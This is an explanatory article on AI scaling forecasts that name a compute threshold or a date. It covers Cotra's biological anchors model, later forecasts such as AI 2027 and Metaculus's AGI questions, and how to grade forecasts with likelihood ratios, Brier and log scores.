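# Scaling forecasts that name a compute threshold or a date: what they predicted for 2020 to 2026 and how to grade them

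## Forecasts that name an amount of compute or a date

The scaling hypothesis is a family of claims about what happens to artificial neural networks when developers train them with more computing power. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, an algorithm compares the network's predictions with the right answers and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the predictions more accurate, repeating this many times over. Language models, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, learn mostly by predicting the next word of a text.

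Most versions of the scaling hypothesis claim only that bigger training runs make better models. Some also specify the amount of computation that would be enough for AI as capable as a person, or the year such AI would arrive. Researchers and AI companies published several such forecasts between 2020 and 2025, and enough time has passed to start comparing them with what happened.

### Training compute

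Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb for ordinary language models of about six operations per parameter for every token of training text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Two of the six are for predicting the next token, and four are for calculating how to correct the parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, has about 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The rule therefore gives about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the 3.14 × 10²³ reported in OpenAI's paper on the model, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020).

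Forecasters usually compare amounts of compute in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists Google's PaLM (2022) at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about eight times GPT-3, or 0.9 OOM more. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps a public database of AI models, estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 (2023). The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4 (2025), at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 1,600 times GPT-3, or 3.2 OOMs more. Epoch AI also estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or one OOM roughly every 17 months.

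Recent compute figures are less certain than older ones because leading developers have mostly stopped publishing the details. Epoch AI marks its GPT-4 estimate as low-precision, and its Grok 4 figure rests largely on public statements by xAI that Epoch describes as often vague. For some other models, Epoch estimates compute from test scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is about a third of an OOM, or half a year's growth, which hardly matters to a forecast that spans ten OOMs but matters a lot to a forecast about next year.

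Forecasters like FLOP because they can also be converted into money. Epoch AI divides a run's FLOP by the number a chip actually delivers per hour, then multiplies by the chip's hourly price. For example, GPT-4's training run used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nvidia's H800 chip has a peak speed just under 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so at 30% of that peak the run would need about 20 million chip-hours and cost around $40 million at an illustrative $2 an hour. Hardware has grown fast enough to make a run of that size routine. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) calculated that the largest site at the end of 2025 could complete that many every month.

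### What scaling laws predict

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from under a thousand to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss falls as a power law as the model, the data or the compute grows. Each doubling of the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, so the returns diminish. The internal proportions of the network barely affected the loss. A developer can therefore train small models, fit the curve and predict the loss of a large model before training it.

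Researchers disagreed about how to divide compute between model size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any increase into a bigger model, so that ten times the compute meant about 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. They attributed part of the disagreement to Kaplan's team using one fixed training schedule for every model, which made runs on less text look worse than they could have been. To test their rule, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as the older Gopher, a quarter of the parameters and about four times the text, and it beat Gopher across a wide range of tests. So training compute alone does not determine how good a model is, even when the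 scaling curve is smooth.

Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that loss cannot fall to zero, because some of what people write is unpredictable, so the curve must flatten somewhere. They also had no theory of why the power law holds, and the reason was still unclear in 2025, according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*

The larger gap is that scaling laws predict loss, and nobody has a reliable way to translate a given loss into a list of things the model can do. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". GPT-3 soon showed one such change, the ability to pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the essayist Gwern Branwen extended the loss curve by another three orders of magnitude of compute and wrote that he did not know what a model at that point would be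 able to do, and knew of nobody who did.

Some researchers call an ability emergent when small models lack it and large ones have it. Researchers dispute whether these jumps in ability are real. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) argued that many of them result from how answers are scored. On arithmetic problems, GPT models seem to leap from failure to success when only fully correct answers count, but the leap disappears when nearly correct answers earn partial credit. Even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right, a forecaster still has to specify in advance the score, the level it will reach, and the amount of compute required.

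### The weak and the strong hypothesis

The weak scaling hypothesis is that more compute will keep improving models. The strong scaling hypothesis is that more compute, applied to roughly the methods developers already have, is enough to reach human-level AI. Someone can believe the first and reject the second. For example, the LessWrong essay *larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that people would make wonderful things with larger models, but that those models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not.

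Branwen argued that a model that predicted text as well as a person could do any text-based job a person can. A model first learns letter frequencies, then words, then grammar, and each removes a large part of its error. The remaining errors involve harder things, such as who in a story is still alive or whether ice cream melts in a freezer. Each such mistake adds only a tiny amount to the average loss, so the last small improvements demand the most understanding. He put human performance at around 0.7 bits of error per character, with the models of 2020 more than 0.4 bits behind. He also listed reasons for doubt. Closing the gap might take more text than exists, or the models might use their capacity to memorise facts and never learn to reason. I find no flaw in his account of what a model that closed the gap could do, but his argument includes no estimate of the compute needed to close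 it.

Other sources define "weak" and "strong" differently. Branwen used "weak" for a view he ascribed to DeepMind, that researchers must still invent the right algorithms piece by piece, after which each piece will scale. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) used "weak" for the power law in loss and "strong" for the claim that new abilities appear unexpectedly as loss falls.

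### Why a number makes the difference

The philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argued that the power law is easy to test but not very interesting by itself. If loss stops falling as compute grows, the law is false. The claim about new abilities matters far more, but they judged it untestable as it stands because nobody who makes it specifies which abilities will appear or when. The strong hypothesis has the same weakness, because its supporters can respond to any disappointing model by saying that the next one will be larger.

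A forecast that names an amount of compute or a date can be shown to be wrong. A compute-indexed forecast might claim that 10³⁰ FLOP will suffice for human-level AI. That claim is wrong if a competent developer uses 10³⁰ FLOP and gets something less. A date-indexed forecast says when the capability will arrive, such as "by the end of 2027", and can be graded once that date passes. However, it can fail because investors lost interest, which reveals little about whether compute suffices. A compute threshold tests that hypothesis more directly, but it may be decades before any company can afford to reach it, and a company that does may not announce it.

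Forecasters can turn a compute requirement into a date by estimating how fast available compute will grow. If the requirement is ten orders of magnitude away, reaching it takes twenty years at half an order of magnitude a year, or ten years at one. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report used this method. Karnofsky wrote in *Forecasting transformative AI* that training a model ten times the size of a human brain on tasks that take days or months of thought would have cost about a million trillion dollars when he wrote, far more than the world's wealth. Cotra projected falling costs and rising budgets to find when budgets would cover the cost.

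One reason the cost falls is algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that by 2019 the best image recognition program needed about 44 times less compute than a 2012 program to do equally well, so the requirement had halved roughly every 16 months. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a reference year. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP with methods four times as efficient as those of 2020 therefore counts as 4 × 10²⁵ in 2020 terms. Cotra stated her requirements in 2020 terms, so comparing them with the raw FLOP of a later model mixes different units.

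### Training stages and measures of capability

GPT-3's training consisted of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data. Developers now follow pretraining with further stages, called post-training. The one that uses the most compute is often reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm rewards the model for reaching a goal, such as a correct solution to a mathematics problem. According to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, xAI reported using ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Because of this shift, a newer model may not use more training compute than an older one. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less than the earlier GPT-4.5, because OpenAI chose to expand post-training, where extra compute brought larger gains.

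Test-time compute is the compute a model uses while it answers. Reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning to work through long chains of steps before answering. They use a lot of test-time compute, so their test scores no longer reflect training compute alone.

Two measures of capability recur. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Cotra's "horizon length" is a different quantity, roughly the amount of data needed to tell whether a change to a model made it better or worse. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many standard tests into one score.

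### The forecasts

Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. She spread her probabilities over several estimates of the compute required, most of them based on the human brain. According to Epoch AI's summary, the model gave about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052 that Cotra rounded to 2050. In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a model that added the effect of AI speeding up AI research. This brought the median for AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work) to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*.

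The later forecasts have much nearer dates. *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, counts orders of magnitude of effective compute and extends the count to 2027. Anthropic stated its expectation in a submission to the White House in March 2025. *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a month-by-month scenario. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman announced two dated research goals. These are strictly targets, which a company can influence in a way that an outside forecaster cannot.

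| Author | Year | Index | Headline claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2020 | FLOP, converted into a date | Even odds of transformative AI by about 2050 |
| Davidson | 2023 | FLOP, converted into a date | Median date for AGI of 2043 |
| Aschenbrenner | 2024 | Date, argued from OOMs of effective compute | AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible" |
| Anthropic | 2025 | Date | Powerful AI systems in late 2026 or early 2027 |
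| Kokotajlo and colleagues | 2025 | Date | AI that outperforms the best human programmers in early 2027, superintelligence by the end of that year |
| OpenAI | 2025 | Date | An automated research intern by September 2026, an automated AI researcher by March 2028 |

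## Stating what a forecast commits to

A headline like "AGI by 2027" combines several claims, some of which may turn out true and others false. To grade it, a reader has to separate those claims, find out how confident the forecaster was, and decide what event would count as success.

### Inputs, capability and date

A scaling forecast that ends in a year usually rests on three linked claims:

- Inputs: spending, chips and algorithms improve at a stated rate, so the effective compute of the largest training run grows by a stated amount each year.
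- Capability: a stated amount of effective compute yields a stated capability.
- Date: the capability therefore arrives by a stated year.

Suppose a forecaster in 2020 claims that the largest training run uses 10²⁴ FLOP of effective compute, that this grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, and that human-level AI requires 10³⁰ FLOP. Closing the six-OOM gap takes ten years, so the forecast is human-level AI by 2030. Now suppose that effective compute grows by 1.2 OOMs a year and reaches 10³⁰ FLOP in 2025, with a model well short of human level. The forecaster underestimated both the growth rate and the compute required. But if human-level AI requires 10³⁶ FLOP, developers reach it in 2030, and the forecast date is right because the two errors cancel.

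The date can also be wrong when the other two claims are right. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) quotes Cotra as writing that her model probably overstates the chance of transformative AI in the first few years, because a developer who can afford the compute may still lack the data or have testing and regulation to get through. She expected the model to understate the chance over fifty years or so, because researchers would probably have found some other route by then.

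Hadshar also reports that the Forecasting Research Institute kept Cotra's estimates of the compute required but replaced some of her input estimates with those of superforecasters who had taken part in its 2022 tournament. Superforecasters are people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. Changing only these inputs lowered the chance of being able to afford enough compute by 2030 from about 8% to about 3%, and moved the median year from 2050 to about 2080.

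Some forecasters agree about how fast models will improve on tests but disagree about what the tests measure. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, this is a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that human-level AI is several decades away. The capability claim can therefore fail because extra compute doesn't produce the expected test scores, or because a model reaches those scores and still cannot do the job.

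### What one outcome can show

The arrival of human-level AI in 2029 would not prove that 8% was the wrong probability, because events with an 8% chance happen about once in every twelve or thirteen tries. A single outcome refutes a forecaster outright only if the forecaster said 0% or 100%. It can still favour one forecaster over another, and the strength of that evidence is the ratio of the probabilities the two gave to what happened.

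Take two forecasters. Forecaster A gives 8% to human-level AI by 2030, roughly the figure from Cotra's model, and forecaster B gives 50%.

- If it arrives by then, B gave 50% to the outcome and A gave 8%. The evidence favours B by 50/8, or 6.25 to 1.
- If it does not, A gave 92% to the outcome and B gave 50%. The evidence favours A by 92/50, or 1.84 to 1.

Someone who trusted both forecasts equally beforehand should put about 86% on B after an arrival, but only about 65% on A after a non-arrival. Non-arrival is weak evidence against B because B gave it a 50% chance by 2030. It would take five non-arrivals in a row, on unrelated questions, to favour A by more than 20 to 1, and forecasts about AI are seldom unrelated because most depend on the same few assumptions about compute.

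The calculation also requires a probability, which many forecasters leave out. Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 gives none. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that some of the company's wording sounds like more than 50% and some like more than 25%. It assumes about 50% for the sake of argument and gives its own estimate of around 6%. Redwood would call the prediction clearly wrong if no such system exists by the start of July 2027. That result would favour Redwood's forecast by 94/50, or 1.88 to 1. If Anthropic meant 25%, the ratio shrinks to 1.25 to 1, which is very weak evidence.

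Scoring rules extend the comparison to many questions. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and scores closer to zero are better.

| | It arrives by 2030 | It does not |
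|---|---|---|
| A's Brier score (8%) | 0.846 | 0.006 |
| B's Brier score (50%) | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| A's log score (8%) | −2.526 | −0.083 |
| B's log score (50%) | −0.693 | −0.693 |

If human-level AI arrives, the log scores differ by 1.833, the natural logarithm of 6.25, so adding differences in log score is equivalent to multiplying the ratios above.

Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². Its slope with respect to q is 2(q − p), so the expected score is lowest when q equals p. The rules penalize confident mistakes differently. The Brier score never exceeds 1, but the log score has no upper limit. If an event happens, a forecast of 1% gets a log score of 4.6, and a forecast of 0.1% gets 6.9.

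Brier scores on questions with different deadlines do not show which forecaster was better. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that he gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major open mathematics problem, of the Millennium Prize kind, by December 2027. In September 2026 AI seems to have solved one, although formal validation could take years. If the proof stands, his Brier score is 0.86, and he calls the estimate "woefully off". Aidan McLau gave 60% to one of OpenAI's o-series models solving a Millennium problem in 2025. He missed, for a Brier score of 0.36. But his probability for the longer period to December 2027 could not have been below 60%, so if the proof stands, he gave the outcome of Todd's question at least about 8.6 times the probability Todd did.

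Even a long list of questions may fail to separate two good forecasters. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, compared its professional forecasters with AI bots on 122 shared questions in the last quarter of 2024. The professionals beat the best bot on log scores, but if the two were equally skilled, a gap that large would still occur by chance about 8% of the time.

The choice of forecasts also affects the grade. McLau's forecast comes from *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection in which most of the forecasts for 2025 were too optimistic about AI. One reason, which the collection acknowledges, is that people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to expect a lot. Todd scored surveys, forecasting panels and himself against the 18 months of progress up to October 2026, a period that includes much of 2025, and found that they had mostly underestimated it. A grader should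 therefore fix the list of forecasts before knowing how they turned out.

### Which event counts

A's and B's odds can be compared only if both were forecasting the same event, and "human-level AI" names a specific event only if someone has written down what would count as reaching it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of participants after its tournament showed how much the wording matters. Hadshar reports that superforecasters gave 13% to "AGI" by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or a comparably large transformation. They gave 3.8% to "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as world GDP more than 15% above its previous annual record. During the tournament, their median date for "advanced AI", defined by a set of tests, was 2060. The survey answers deserve only moderate weight, because the institute offered no incentive for accuracy and the answers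 were inconsistent. For example, about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 at least even odds, but about 38% agreed that it would arise by the end of 2072. Still, carelessness alone is unlikely to explain the difference between a 50% chance by 2060 and a 13% chance by 2070.

Published forecasts vary at least as much:

- Transformative AI, in Cotra's sense, depends on how much the software changes the world, so machines that merely complement human workers could qualify.
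- AGI has many definitions. *2025 in AI predictions* includes AI that can do all jobs (David Patterson), AI that can replace people in most jobs, weighted by power, for less than they cost (Andrew Critch), and an algorithm that proves theorems as competently as the person making the forecast (Victor Taelin).
- Powerful AI, in Anthropic's sense, matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. Redwood Research took this to imply that AI could do virtually all AI research, and the vast majority of office jobs that people can do remotely.
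- An automated coder is AI that takes over programming at an AI company. *AI 2027* called its version a "superhuman coder", able to do any coding task that the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply.

Lifland's medians for such targets span more than three years. He gave May 2031 for an automated coder, March 2032 for a superhuman AI researcher and July 2034 for superintelligence. A report could fairly cite him as expecting AGI in either 2031 or 2034, depending on which target it calls AGI.

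Suppose that in December 2028 an AI company has a system that does all of the company's programming, faster and more cheaply than its best software engineers. People cannot distinguish the system from a person in two hours of conversation, and it scores well on every written exam. But it cannot direct a robot to assemble a model car, the best biologists and engineers still outperform it, and world GDP grew 3% that year.

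| Target | Has it arrived? |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (*AI 2027*) | Yes |
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | Yes, once the developer shows or credibly claims that it can learn a certain Atari game |
| First general AI system (Metaculus) | No, because of the model car |
| Powerful AI (Anthropic) | No, because of the biologists and engineers |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute's survey) | No, because it cannot fully substitute for human labour |
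| Transformative AI (same survey) | No, because growth is far below 15% |

In this scenario, someone who had forecast "AGI by 2028" without defining AGI could claim success, and a critic could call the same forecast a failure, with both citing accurate facts.

One way around the problem is to settle the forecast by a vote. In *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel whether, before 2100, more than half of the panellists will agree that AGI exists. The median forecast was that this would happen by 2050. A vote can account for things that no test covers, but panellists may become harder to impress as AI improves, so they are partly forecasting their own future standards.

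### Metaculus's two questions

The platform Metaculus took the opposite approach and wrote detailed rules. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, opened the easier of its two main AGI questions in January 2020. An early copy, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, still used the grander name. Its rules require a single system that can do all of the following:

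- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversing with it, of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest;
- score at least 90% on Winograd problems, which test whether a reader can work out from common sense what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
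- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The harder question is about the "first general AI system". *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site, Manifold, lists the conditions. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test that uses images and audio as well as text, in which judges ask difficult questions meant to expose the machine. It must average 90% on a broad set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject, and solve at least 90% of interview-level programming problems on its first attempt. It must also be able to direct suitable robotic hardware to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions.

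These rules are much clearer than "human-level", but they still have problems. A developer's "confident credible statement" can settle either question without a public demonstration. No outsider can count the SAT exams in a commercial model's training data. Small changes to a test can also matter a great deal. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes an experiment in which people talked for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and picked the AI as the human 73% of the time. That would be an impressive pass in a short chat with ordinary people, but it shows little about how a model would do in two hours with judges who are trying to identify the machine.

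Each running median combines thousands of individual predictions. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that the median date for weakly general AI was 2050 in early 2020, October 2042 about two years later, and January 2026 in 2023. January 2026 passed without the question resolving. Later medians appear in stored copies of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), and in a February 2026 figure from Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*.

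| Copy stored | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | not available | April 2030 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | not available | April 2033 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The median for the harder question moved more than three years later during 2025, then about two and a half years earlier by October 2026. The weaker question's median ended close to where it had been a year before, though snapshots this far apart would miss any swing in between. Forecasts on the harder question also became less spread out. In August 2025 the middle half of predictions on Metaculus ran from November 2027 to December 2041, and by late October 2026 Metaculus showed a range from March 2028 to October 2036. New forecasters joined during this period, so some of the movement may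 reflect who was forecasting rather than changes of mind.

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* compared researchers who had published at least two dated forecasts. In 2025 several of them, including Kokotajlo, Lifland and Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei, moved their dates later. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. FutureSearch applied one definition to all the forecasts, that AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people, and admitted that it fit some of them poorly. The direction of each person's revisions is therefore more reliable than the differences between forecasters' dates.

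Some Metaculus forecasters do not seem to be working from the written rules. On the October 2026 list, the median wait between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI is 28.1 months. Counting from September 2027, the median date for weakly general AI, this puts superintelligence in January 2030. That is ten months before the median date for the "first general AI system", which must be able to talk convincingly for two hours, pass exams and assemble a model Ferrari. Adding medians is only a rough method, and far fewer people answered the question about superintelligence.

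## Checking forecasts of how much compute human-level AI needs

Forecasters compared computers with brains long before anyone proposed the scaling hypothesis. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a humanlike machine would need to perform about ten trillion (10¹³) operations a second. He projected that a $10 million supercomputer would reach this speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. The first projection came true in 2003, when Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Apple desktop computers into a machine that ran at about that speed and cost about $5 million. However, nobody knew how to give it humanlike intelligence. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted in about 2000 that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s.

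Moravec's figure of 10¹³ operations a second is for the speed at which a brain runs, and it doesn't include the computation a machine needs for training. At that speed, a brain performs about 10²² operations in its first 32 years. OpenAI used 30 times that many to train GPT-3.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, therefore estimated the compute needed to train a single transformative model with the methods of 2020.

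### From the speed of a brain to a training run

Cotra estimated that the human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each fires roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. She guessed that an artificial network would be less efficient and need ten times as much compute, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second". A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, which for reading is three or four words.

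She then estimated the size of such a network. Existing networks perform a fairly fixed number of operations per parameter, so she assumed about 30 FLOP per parameter per subjective second. That gives 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3.

Her formula for the training compute is:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP per subjective second and P is the number of parameters. H is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience needed to judge whether a change to the model helps. K × P^α is the number of training examples of that length. In one of her examples K is 1,700 and α is 0.8, so a bigger model needs more examples but slightly fewer per parameter.

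With 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, those values give about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples. If each example lasts 8.8 hours, it takes about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the whole run takes 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. Cotra's median for this case is about seven times lower, at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. She drew each input from a range of values instead of using a single central value.

She was most uncertain about the horizon. She thought any value from one second to 32 years was plausible, and split that range into three bands that each span a factor of a thousand. The median is 32 seconds for the short band, 8.8 hours for the medium band and about a year for the long band.

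The argument for a long horizon starts from how slowly machines learn. A professional StarCraft player trains for a few years, while DeepMind's AlphaStar needed the equivalent of 400,000 years of play. GPT-3 was trained on about 3,000 years' worth of reading and was still much less useful than a person in nearly every language job. Cotra thought a transformative model would have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as people. She doubted that researchers could write such a good learning algorithm by hand, so training would have to discover one. Evolution discovered ours by selecting among animals whose generations lasted months or years, and training might need trials of similar length.

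Cotra also gave reasons why short trials could be enough. Human supervisors could reward behaviour that they expect to produce good results later, so that training never has to wait for those results. A model could learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together. Skills learned on short problems might also carry over to long ones. In a toy calculation, she gave a fraction q of the training data to the shortest skills, the same fraction of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on. With q at 0.8 the effective horizon is 15 minutes, and with q at 0.2 it is 4.4 years. Nobody knew what q was, and the compute estimates for those two values differ by about five orders of magnitude.

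### The other anchors and their weights

Three more anchors estimate the requirement in other ways.

The lifetime anchor is the computation a human brain performs while growing up, about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised this by a factor of about 1,000, partly because existing models needed far more experience than a child. GPT-3, for example, was trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text. She considered this anchor unlikely because it implied that companies could already build transformative AI for between $30 million and $1 billion and had not noticed.

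The genome anchor keeps the brain's computing speed and a horizon of years but assumes only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. Evolution searched over compact genomes that grow into large brains, and perhaps researchers could do the same. Cotra doubted they could design such a network soon. She found the anchor more useful as a guess at how much of the learning needs long trials.

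The evolution anchor adds up the compute of every nervous system since the first animals with neurons. Cotra assumed that 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time. Because the typical ancestor was tiny, she gave each one a nervous system like a nematode worm's, running at 10⁴ FLOP per second. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, this comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

| Anchor | Median training compute, with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
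|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | not estimated | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's judgement, and she said others might reasonably choose different ones. Epoch AI's summary of the report gives slightly different weights for the neural network anchors, with 15% on the short horizon and 20% on the long one. In both versions, the running total of the weights, added from the lowest anchor up, passes half at the medium horizon, so the median requirement is near 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, about eleven orders of magnitude above GPT-3. According to Astral Codex Ten, removing every anchor except the medium horizon barely changes the dates.

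The exotic anchors are therefore less important than they look, and removing the worm calculation gives much the same forecast. Removing it would not answer critics such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who doubted whether any comparison with biology could show how much compute human-level AI needs.

### From a requirement to a probability for each year

Cotra then forecast how much effective compute a developer could buy. She expected:

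- Price: the cost of a given amount of compute halves about every 2.5 years, until it has fallen by six OOMs.
- Spending: the most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025. The figure then doubles every two years until it approaches a cap of 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.
- Algorithms: the compute needed for a given result halves every two to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, up to a limit.

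The price and algorithm figures come from Epoch AI's summary and from Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which also gives the doubling time for spending.

To get the probability for a year, Cotra took the compute a developer could afford by then and found the share of each anchor's distribution that lay below it. She multiplied each share by the anchor's weight and added the results. The calculation for 2030 can be roughly reconstructed. She took 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar as an optimistic price for 2020, which becomes 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar in 2030 if it improves at her rate. Spending reaches about $5.7 billion, which buys 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP. With five years of better algorithms, that is worth between 2.4 × 10²⁸ and 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2020 terms.

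That is a little above the lifetime anchor's median, so the anchor contributes roughly three of its five percentage points. The lower tails of the other anchors contribute the rest of the 8% that Cotra's model gave for 2030. Hadshar reports that the model gave about 46% for 2050. The probability cannot exceed 90%, because Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if the requirement was larger than any anchor predicted.

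In August 2022 Cotra moved her own median ten years earlier, to 2040, partly because she had lowered her estimate of the price of compute. Hadshar lists three corrections to that estimate: Nvidia's A100 chip was two to three times as powerful as the older chip Cotra had used as a reference, large companies paid a half to a third of the rental price, and developers used about half of a chip's peak speed instead of a third. Together these make compute 6 to 14 times cheaper, or about one order of magnitude. At the growth rates in her model, a tenfold drop in price moves the forecast about two and a half years earlier, so cheaper compute accounts for only about a quarter of the ten-year shift.

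### What happened to the inputs by 2025

Cotra's forecast of the largest training run in 2025 was very close. If the price of compute fell at her rate from 2020, $1 billion would buy about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. Epoch AI's rough estimate for Grok 4, the largest known run that year, is 5 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends*, which compared its projections with Cotra's anchors, expected the largest run of 2025 to use about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range up to 1.4 × 10²⁶. The estimate for Grok 4 is more than three times the top of that range.

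It is less clear whether anyone spent $1 billion on a training run. At the rates used earlier for GPT-4, a run of Grok 4's size would cost a little over $900 million. A company that owns its chips pays less, and Epoch AI put the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at only about $400 million. The actual figure is probably between Cotra's conservative forecast of $300 million and her best guess of $1 billion. Hadshar reports that in 2022 Cotra became less confident of a $1 billion run by 2025, so her first forecast of spending was the better one. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected only $35 million for 2024.

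Ajeya Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress was too low. She expected the compute needed for a given result to halve every two to 3.5 years, which is a gain of 1.2x to 1.4x a year. Astral Codex Ten puts the measured rate at about 3.0x a year, meaning that the compute needed falls by two thirds each year.

Cotra warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other. She started from Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time for image recognition, and from a reading of an older study in which the requirement halved every 13 to 36 months. She lengthened these times because she thought researchers would make slower progress on a broad task that nobody had yet trained a model to do than on a simple benchmark they could aim at directly.

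Lengthening the halving times was a mistake, but it accounts for only a quarter to a third of the error on a logarithmic scale. The image recognition result she started from accounts for the rest, because halving every 16 months is equivalent to about 1.7x a year, still far below 3.0x. Astral Codex Ten attributes this to the choice of task, arguing that algorithms improve faster on hard problems, where researchers have more left to discover, and that matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy one.

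But Cotra's reason for caution still hasn't had a proper test. The 3.0x figure measures how much less compute developers need to match the performance of earlier models. It may overstate how fast the compute needed for transformative AI is falling, because no such model exists yet to measure against.

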